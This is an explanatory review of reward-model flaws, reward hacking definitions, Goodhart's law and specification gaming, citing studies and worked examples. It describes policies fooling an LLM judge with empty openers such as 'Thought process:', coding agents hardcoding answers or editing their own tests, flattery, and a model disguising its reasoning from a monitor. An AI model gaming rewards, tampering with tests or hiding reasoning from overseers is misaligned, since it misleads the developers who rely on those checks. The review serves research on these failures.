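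A scorer can have every relevant input and still fail because it cannot combine them. A movement counts as a scratch only if it touches the right spot, travels a minimum distance from the last point of contact and stays below a maximum force. The scorer received all the measurements needed to apply this rule but never learned it, even with more data, perfect labels and no distractors. Its performance improved drastically when the researchers added a single input for whether a scratch had occurred. Correctness in a long mathematical answer is arguably more like scratching than like the cheetah's speed, because it depends on many steps that matter only in combination.

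### When more data helps

Tien and colleagues trained mainly on a fixed set of recordings, which is known as offline learning. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) examined what such datasets leave out. They use "reward confusion" to mean that the true reward depends on one feature but the learned reward relies on a correlated one instead. They built six small grid worlds for their tests. In some, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good recordings end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped.

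The researchers limited poor recordings to 10 per cent of each dataset, reasoning that failures are damaging in real life and so tend to be rare in the data. With so few contrasts, the outcome varied a good deal with the random starting point of training. In one set of 25 runs of standard preference learning, six failed. The two-weight example would suggest this, because when the data barely determine the weights, the weights learned depend on accidents such as the initial settings.

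More data helped here, but only in large amounts. Chen and colleagues designed a method that picks informative comparisons and ranks the recordings in a single order. Standard training needed about ten times as many pairs as this method to give equally consistent results, and some runs still failed with six times as many. Their method failed in two of 25 runs and the standard method failed in six, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.08).

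More data helps much less when no training comparison separates the causal feature from the spurious one. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained scorers on simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task the larger cube always had the same colour, so size and colour predicted the label equally well. When the task was to pick up the cube, a standard Bradley–Terry scorer was right on 98 per cent of new pairs with the usual colours, but on 54 per cent after the researchers swapped the colours. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved standard methods only marginally.

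In the same study, reliance on colour depended heavily on the form of the input. With numerical descriptions of the scene, the scorer for the task of pulling the larger cube was still right on 86.7 per cent of colour-swapped pairs. With camera images it was right on only 5.3 per cent, which means it nearly always chose by colour. Its accuracy with the usual colours was 100 per cent for both inputs. The annotator's rule and the correlation were also the same, so the most likely reason for the difference is that colour is easier than size to extract from an image.

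Hwang and colleagues gave the scorer a short reason with each label, for example that the cube is larger, and trained it to base its preference on that reason. Accuracy on colour-swapped pairs in the picking task rose to as much as 91.3 per cent with 2,000 comparisons. A reason adds information that a choice alone leaves out, but the researchers wrote these reasons and all of them were true.

Even highly accurate labels are not enough if they cover too little. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied simulated robots that plan by trying out many movements and favouring those that a scorer rates highly. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips of a robot opening a drawer, and, excluding ties, the labels matched the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. A robot that only imitated earlier behaviour opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but when the robot searched hard for movements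 that the scorer rated highly, it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The planner used an exact simulation of the robot's movements, so the fault lay with the scorer.

With 2,000 computer-generated labels, searching harder became safe on the drawer task, even though the labels matched the true ranking on only 86 to 88 per cent of pairs. On a plate-sliding task, the same number of labels was not enough, and searching harder cut the true return from 977 to 319. Bakshi and Bose derive a bound for scorers that add up weighted features. In this bound, the number of labels needed for safe search grows in proportion to a measure of how much more the candidate plans vary than the labelled examples. If a robot can reach behind the head, adding 10,000 labelled examples with the spoon in front of the face would do little to lower that measure.

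Some correlations can influence training however much data there is. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. They find that reliance on spurious features can arise in two ways even with unlimited data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, restate these using $\Delta\phi$, the winner's features minus the loser's:

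$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_s] \neq 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_c^{\top}] \neq 0$$

where $s$ marks the spurious features and $c$ the causal ones. The left-hand condition means that winners differ from losers on average in a spurious feature, so the feature predicts the winner directly. The right-hand one means that spurious and causal differences tend to occur together, so a spurious feature picks up some of the causal one's predictive power.

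Both conditions hold in the example where 80 per cent of correct answers are longer. Winners are longer in 74 per cent of pairs and shorter in 26 per cent, an average difference of 0.48. For correctness, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If both weights start at zero, the first update moves each in proportion to its feature's average difference, so the length weight initially grows 60 per cent as fast as the correctness weight. The length weight returns to zero only if training continues long enough and correctness is one of the scorer's inputs.

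In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) conclude that preference training makes AI systems give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even when every label is correct. This is too strong if taken literally, because the weight on length reaches zero under ideal conditions. Their experiment shows that those conditions can fail in practice. They trained a small language model to choose hotels from data in which good ratings correlated with irrelevant details such as street numbers, and it performed poorly once they removed or reversed the correlation. They describe this as a way that goal misgeneralisation can arise, in which a policy learns to pursue a correlate of its intended goal.

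### Who asks and who labels

In the examples so far, the problem comes from the answers or the scorer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also consider the people who give the preferences, and set out the conditions needed to learn from preference data how changing an answer would change someone's preference. Some of these conditions are standard in medical statistics, where researchers similarly have to learn a drug's effect from patients who were not randomly assigned to take it.

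Consistency requires the recorded label to be the preference the person would express if shown that pair. It fails if, for example, the choice also depends on which answer appeared first. Unconfoundedness requires that nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs people see and which answers they prefer. Positivity requires that every relevant combination of person, prompt and answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

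Positivity cannot hold for whole texts, because almost every possible answer is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that preferences depend on a limited number of underlying factors, such as truthfulness and conciseness. The scorer's internal representation must capture every factor that matters (latent sufficiency), and every combination of those factors must be possible in the data (latent positivity). The dataset in which the correct answer was always longer violates latent positivity, and the scorer that could not recognise correctness violates latent sufficiency.

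Medical experts who like jargon confound the data because they choose their own questions. Suppose they prefer the answer with more jargon 80 per cent of the time, while other people prefer it 30 per cent of the time, whatever the question. Experts ask 90 per cent of the technical questions and 10 per cent of the everyday ones. Jargon then wins on 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30, or 75 per cent, of technical questions and on 35 per cent of everyday ones. The type of question doesn't affect anyone's preference in this example, but a scorer that sees only the text learns to favour jargon in answers to technical questions. A patient who asks a technical question will then get an answer written for doctors.

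Without a record of who gave each label, the groups may be impossible to recover. If experts and others are equally numerous and judge the same questions, they choose jargon 55 per cent of the time overall, as would a single group with a mild preference for it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

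Other researchers are more optimistic about learning from existing data. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden spurious and non-spurious factors together generate the text, and prove that a learner can then recover the non-spurious ones. The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the two-weight example, the labels fit every split equally well, so a method needs something besides the labels to find the right one.

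### Collecting data by experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers assign questions to annotators at random and deliberately vary the answers when collecting preferences. In the jargon example, a developer would give each question to a randomly chosen expert or layperson, in equal numbers. Jargon would then win 55 per cent of the time on both technical and everyday questions, so the developer could see that the type of question makes no difference. If the developer also recorded each annotator's group, they could see the gap between 80 and 30 per cent. For length, the developer would include short correct answers and long wrong ones instead of waiting for a policy to produce them.

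A drawback of random assignment is that people must judge questions they would never have asked. A layperson comparing two answers about drug interactions may choose almost at random or rely on layout, which replaces a confounder with noise or another superficial cue. Deliberate contrasts also require the developer to know which features to separate, and someone looking at the feeding robot's recordings might not have thought to put a spoon behind a person's head.

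Another option is to label what the policy produces during training, so that its behaviour exposes the gaps. The evidence for this is mixed. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and retrained the scorer. The scorer's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Bakshi and Bose, by contrast, found that labelling the planner's movements helped more than any other remedy they tried. The tasks and methods differ too much to say which result is more typical.

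None of these designs removes a preference annotators share, so developers who do not want length to affect the score may still have to correct the labels or find other evidence of quality.

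## When does reliance on a superficial cue count as reward hacking?

A reward model that favours length is flawed even before anyone trains a policy against it. Some researchers call that flaw reward hacking. Others use the term only if optimising the score could make a policy worse, and still others only once it has.

### Hacking as a fault in the scorer

Srivastava and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean a reward model's own reliance on spurious features, so any scorer whose scores change with those features counts. The definition involves no policy or optimisation, so a single pair of edited answers can show reward hacking.

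Even researchers who study the same biases use the term "reward hacking" differently. Deng and Yang (2024) coined "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where data and offline training reinforce spurious features. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues call the reward model's faults biases and say that reward hacking happens when a policy learns undesirable behaviour from a flawed reward model.

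### Hackable pairs of reward functions

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the term its first formal definition. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi') > J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi)$$

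Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at one point. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns one proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy and the owner's reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because one clean room can never score higher than two.

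Very few proxies are unhackable when policies can choose at random. Suppose a question has three answers with true rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and a scorer gives them 10, 4 and 0. The scorer ranks every answer correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 4. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst answers averages 5 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, however, a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

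Skalse and colleagues conclude from this result that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They also concede that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict because it covers every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little if the dishwashing reward would undervalue that.

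### Doing worse than the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that picks out realistic failures. They argue that optimising the exact opposite of the true reward shouldn't count, because nobody would have considered it a reasonable proxy. They also needed a threshold for how bad the result has to be, since a mediocre outcome isn't necessarily due to hacking. They use a base policy, such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning, to judge both whether the proxy is reasonable and whether the result is bad enough.

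A proxy $\tilde{R}$ qualifies if it correlates with the true reward $R$ on what the base policy does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

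$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The proxy is hackable if at least one policy with the highest possible proxy reward falls below this threshold. The scorer in the coin-toss example is not hackable in this sense, because the only policy with the highest score always gives the best answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

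One experiment in *Correlated Proxies* used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers optimised for speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

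They also trained a chatbot against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The base policy earned a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the small model's score with no penalty for drift lowered the true reward to 9.16, while adding the usual KL penalty at its best setting raised it to 16.81. Optimising the same reward model therefore led to hacking in one case and improvement in the other. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could hack that one too.

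### Reliance without hacking

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 40 of the 50 long answers and 10 of the 50 short ones were correct. Suppose a base policy writes answers to every question in these proportions, and a scorer relies entirely on length, giving 1 to a long answer and 0 to a short one. Its score matches correctness on 80 of the 100 answers and conflicts with it on 20, so the correlation is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, and the scorer qualifies as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. If nobody optimises the policy against this scorer, the policy doesn't change, and half its answers are still correct.

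The table compares three ways of getting the maximum score from this scorer. Correctness is the only intended criterion in the example.

| Policy | Long answers | Correct answers | Worse than the base policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 50% | |
| Returns only the base policy's long answers | 100% | 80% | No |
| Adds filler to every short answer | 100% | 50% | No |
| Writes nothing but filler | 100% | 0% | Yes |

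Selecting long answers helps here, although length never makes an answer correct. The fault is the same in every row under the scorer-level definition. Skalse and colleagues would call the scorer and the true reward a hackable pair, because moving from the base policy to pure filler raises the score and lowers the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues would also call the scorer hackable, but they would say that only the policy in the last row is reward hacking.

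Their threshold excludes the padding in the third row, even though the policy gains proxy reward without improving, which many people would call hacking. If the developers also value the reader's time, padding lowers the true reward and does count. Whether padding is reward hacking therefore depends on the intended criteria as well as the definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that explains why selection was safe in this example:

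$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It penalises behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. A policy that returns only long answers makes each one twice as likely as before, so $\chi^2$ is 1. The proxy gain is one standard deviation, so the right-hand side is (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.33. The standard deviation of correctness is 0.5, so the bound guarantees that at least 67 per cent of answers are correct; the actual figure is 80 per cent. The base policy never writes pure filler, so the bound gives no guarantee for a policy that does.

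### Hacking without reliance

The coin-toss example contains a hackable pair with no spurious feature, because the scorer is wrong only about the size of the differences between answers. A scorer can also make a policy worse than it was at the start by extrapolating a causal feature badly, as happened with the robot that moved a spoon past a person's mouth.

The same can happen with text. Suppose the number of worked examples in an explanation, $n$, determines its quality, $6n - n^2$. The training answers have zero, one or two examples, with qualities of 0, 5 and 8. A straight line that rises by 4 points per example fits these well, so a scorer might learn it. Quality peaks at three examples, but the score keeps rising. A policy that writes seven examples would score about 28, while its true reward would be −7, worse than an answer with none. The scorer uses only the number of examples, which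 is a causal feature throughout, so it would pass any test of invariance to spurious features.

### Why use the looser definition?

The scorer-level definition lets developers find a fault before they train any policy, by editing answers and comparing the scores. They can then repair the scorer. Testing the scorer also shows where the fault lies, whereas a poor policy may result from a bad reward or from a training algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. Developers may train several policies against one scorer, so finding its fault early can prevent the same failure in all of them.

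Fein and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases related to answer order and the styles of particular language models.

However, the looser definition covers harmless reliance on superficial cues and misses bad extrapolation of causal features. It also makes a statement such as "this reward model suffers from reward hacking" ambiguous, because a reader can't tell whether anyone has trained a policy against the model. It is clearer to say that a reward model relies on a spurious feature and that a policy hacks the reward. The choice of wording doesn't change which tests developers can run.

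### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Both usages are often linked to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues applied these categories to reward models in 2022, in experiments with GPT-3 series models.

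**Regressional.** If a score is true quality plus random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to be good and also lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone. Gao and colleagues show that, when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of a high score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

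If quality has a variance of 3 and the error in the score has a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 points above average should be about 3 points better than average. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises, so regressional Goodhart of this kind cannot explain why true reward eventually fell in the experiments.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the errors to depend on quality. If both are normally distributed and quality varies more than the error, selecting for a high score still improves quality without limit. But the paper also gives an example where a few errors are enormous and the largest usually fall on poor answers. Expected quality then shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$ as the minimum accepted score $m$ rises, where $b$ is larger when extreme errors are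 rarer. With $b = 3$, doubling the minimum score cuts expected quality to a quarter. A scorer could be accurate on most answers and still lead to this outcome, because selecting for high scores favors the few answers it overrates most.

In the **extremal** case, optimisation can push answers into a range where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The seven worked examples show what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, where a simple rule fits the observed range but fails outside it. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some point. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

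They fitted the rise and fall of true reward with simple formulas. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated separately for each method. For best-of-N, true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline, represented by $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which they interpret as greater robustness. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but the experiments did not isolate the features responsible.

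Gao and colleagues' example of causal Goodhart also involves answer length. Informativeness makes answers both longer and better, as knowledge did in the school essays, so a policy optimised for length writes longer answers that are no more informative. Length is spurious from the start here, whereas in their extremal example it stops being a good guide only when answers become long enough.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term more narrowly, for cases in which someone's intervention changes the relationship between measure and goal. One of their examples is a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. They classify the problem as regressional or extremal if someone only selects among existing cases and overlooks a common cause.

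In the table of policies, selecting only the base policy's long answers raised correctness from 50 to 80 per cent because those answers were still more informative. Intervening on length by adding filler makes answers longer without making them more informative. Best-of-N only selects, while reinforcement learning can also change how the policy writes. Selecting the longest answer stops helping once all the candidates are equally informative.

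In the **adversarial** case, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. Gao and colleagues reserve this category for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect this in their experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their formulas might break down for more capable ones. A policy can learn to add filler without trying to manipulate the proxy, since training can strengthen the habit because it earns reward.

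### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a case in which optimisation turned a judge's weakness into complete failure. They trained a policy on questions with known answers. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response matched the reference. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

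During one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, such as "Thought process:". The judge consistently accepted these phrases even though they contained no answer to compare with the reference.

The researchers then measured how often various judges accepted ten worthless responses, each just punctuation, a blank space or an opening phrase with no content. They used about 18,000 mathematics and general reasoning questions from five collections. The table shows some of the judges, with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a separate test of how well judges compare ordinary answers with a reference answer.

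| Judge | Worthless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection | VerifyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The comparison between columns is more informative. Accuracy on ordinary answers varied by less than seven percentage points, while the average rate of false acceptance ranged from 6 to 81 per cent. The judge in the collapsed run was more accurate on ordinary answers than GPT-4o but accepted worthless ones more than four times as often. It also agreed closely with human judgments on 500 ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0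 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Such a judge is dangerous because it can reward empty openers more than genuine attempts. Suppose a policy can solve 40 per cent of its training questions, and the judge accepts an empty opener 67 per cent of the time. Genuine attempts then receive an average reward of about 0.40 and openers receive 0.67, so training favours openers although their true reward is zero. If the judge accepted openers 1 per cent of the time, genuine attempts would receive 40 times as much reward as openers. The same rate of false acceptance is more dangerous on hard questions, where genuine attempts receive less reward.

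The policy must also sometimes produce the opener on its own. If it does so once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 sampling will include one for only about 0.16 per cent of questions. Reinforcement learning can make the opener more likely each time it earns a reward, so a rare response can eventually become the usual one.

### The retrained judge

To correct the fault, Zhao and colleagues added new examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it as wrong. Most of these sentences only described what the solution would go on to do. The researchers then trained new judges on all 180,000 examples, after checking that none of the ten test responses was among them.

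The smaller new judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, accepted worthless responses 0.1 per cent of the time on average and 2.9 per cent in the worst case. Its agreement with human judgments was 0.90, so it had not learned to reject everything. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, averaged 1.1 per cent, with a worst case of 11.5 per cent. The untrained base model averaged 12.6 per cent, so ordinary training on judged responses accounted for most of the improvement, and the added fragments mainly reduced the remaining failures.

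Even if the new judge rarely accepts the ten fixed responses, a policy trained against it might find others that it does accept. GPT-4o, for example, also accepted phrases similar in meaning to the original ten. A policy tries a very large number of responses during training, and a single one that the judge often accepts could be enough.

### Does a measured fault predict what the policy will do?

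Zhao and colleagues measured the judge's bias after their policy had exposed it, so their experiment explains a past failure. To test whether the bias predicts such failures, researchers would have to measure it first and then train policies against scorers with different amounts of it.

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. In the simulated robot experiments, however, reward models with low test error still led to policies that failed. These findings are compatible because test error can help to compare similar reward models trained on similar data, even though it doesn't establish whether any of them is safe to optimise. Testing for a particular cue is more direct than measuring overall error,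 but how much the bias matters still depends on how easily the policy can produce the cue and how much reward it can earn in other ways.

Both conditions were present when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and the chatbot became excessively flattering. According to Lambert's lecture slides, which summarise OpenAI's own account, the update added a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the main rewards during reinforcement learning. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning will always optimise whichever objective is easiest to move. The new version did well on standard benchmarks, and users preferred it in comparison tests. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

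## How does this differ from specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its author meant. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. Many researchers use the term interchangeably with reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning systems, introduces reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming". The survey by Wang and colleagues also includes goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and closely related terms.

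Using one name for all these cases is reasonable when describing behaviour, because they look alike from outside. In each, a system competently does something nobody wanted. One name is less useful to someone who has to repair the system, because the fault may lie in a rule that a person wrote, in what a scorer learned from data, in what a policy learned from a correct reward, or in the environment that produces the score. When a reward model relies on spurious features, the fault is in what the scorer learned.

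### Four cases

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and earn extra points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, researchers trained an agent to maximise the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them repeatedly. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it averaged 20 per cent more points than human players. The agent had learned to maximise the score well, but the researchers had chosen the wrong score. They could have corrected this by rewarding progress along the course. A different course might also have prevented the behaviour, since it depended on targets that reappear.

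A reward model that favours length learned to do so from the preference data, without anyone writing a rule that rewards long answers. A policy trained against it then learns to write long answers, much as the boat learned to circle. Retraining the policy against the same reward model would not fix this, so the reward model has to change.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and receives 10 points only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every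 training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the coin mattered little. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline that ignored the coin and moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the trained agent's score could easily have concluded that it was pursuing the coin but doing it badly.

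The fix for CoinRun is to change the training levels while keeping the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that more variety improved it further.

The last case is a coding agent that edits its own tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces an environment in which agents solving programming problems can easily cheat by hardcoding the expected answers or changing the test files. Suppose a test checks that a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A program that always prints 1, 2, 3 passes because the tests cover too little, which is a fault in the written rule. If the agent instead changes the test to accept whatever its program prints, the fault is in the environment, which gave it write access to the file that decides its score. Adding tests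 would catch the hardcoded answer, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can edit those tests too.

| Case | What people specified | What the system learned or did | Where the fault lies | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | A high game score | Circling to hit targets that reappear | The written reward | Reward progress, or stop targets reappearing |
| Scorer that favours length | Criteria for annotators, and a procedure for fitting their choices | Higher scores for longer answers | What the scorer learned, or the labels | Contrasting pairs, or corrected labels |
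| CoinRun | Ten points for the coin | Running to the right-hand end | What the policy learned from levels without contrast | Coins in varied places |
| Coding agent | A program that passes its tests | Changing the tests | The environment, and possibly earlier training | Protected test files and hidden tests |

Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the reward used in training helps identify its cause. A high score indicates a fault in the reward, as when the circling boat scores well in the game or the padded answer scores well with the biased scorer. A low score suggests that the policy learned the wrong lesson from a good reward, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and earns nothing.

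Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In specification gaming the feedback is wrong, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the feedback is right but several goals fit it. They also require that the system still be capable of the intended task. An agent that gets stuck against a wall when its surroundings change doesn't qualify, because it has lost an ability rather than pursued the wrong goal.

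The check requires knowing how the training reward would have treated the behaviour, which is sometimes unknown. Shah and colleagues discuss an answer in which InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have included few harmful questions, in which case "be informative" fitted the data as well as "be informative when the question is harmless". But the labellers' instructions also put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One InstructGPT researcher guessed that labellers had disagreed on such questions, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. To fix the problem, developers would need to add more harmful questions to the training data if the first explanation is right, and change the labellers' instructions if the second is.

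Test editing is the hardest of the four to classify. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from poorly constrained environments, but they call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. A comment in the online discussion of *Specification gaming* treats capturing the task in a reward as a design problem and preventing tampering as an implementation problem. Even a perfect reward function has to run where the agent can't interfere with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralisation, presumably because the agent has come to pursue the reward signal instead of the task. It also points out that a developer can misspecify a goal and the system can then misgeneralise it.

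### Training rewards and tasks given in a prompt

A deployed coding agent usually receives no reward when its tests pass. If it cheats on them, calling this "reward hacking" implies that training caused the behavior, which may not be true. Some researchers argue that the term covers two phenomena that need separate names.

Exploiting a misspecified training reward is different from task gaming. A policy exploits a misspecified reward when, during reinforcement learning, it earns high reward through behaviour that the developers would have preferred the reward not to favour. Behaviour alone cannot establish that this has happened, because it depends on the reward the policy trained on and the reward the developers intended. Task gaming means cheating on a task stated in the prompt, such as a request to make a program pass its tests. A single transcript can be enough to show task gaming, whatever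 caused it.

Reward hacking and specification gaming can each occur without the other. If a reward model slightly favours the word "genuinely", a policy trained against it will overuse the word without cheating on anything a user asked for. Flattery and padding are also usually reward hacking without specification gaming. Another example is a model that learns to disguise its written reasoning because a monitor penalised suspicious thoughts during training.

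Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat even if no faulty reward has ever reinforced cheating. More speculatively, a correct reward might teach a model to persist with hard problems, and that persistence might lead it to cheat when a problem has no honest solution. This would resemble CoinRun, because the training reward would be correct but what the model learned would fail in a new situation.

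The proposed remedy is to keep "reward hacking" for exploitation of the training reward. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction, using "reward hacking" for a problem in training and "cheating" for what models do on evaluations. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want* uses the broader sense. It describes agents that comment out a failing test or delete a user's files, and attributes both behaviors to a policy that training selected for scoring well against graders. This may be true of many agents, but calling the behavior "reward hacking" already assumes that explanation.

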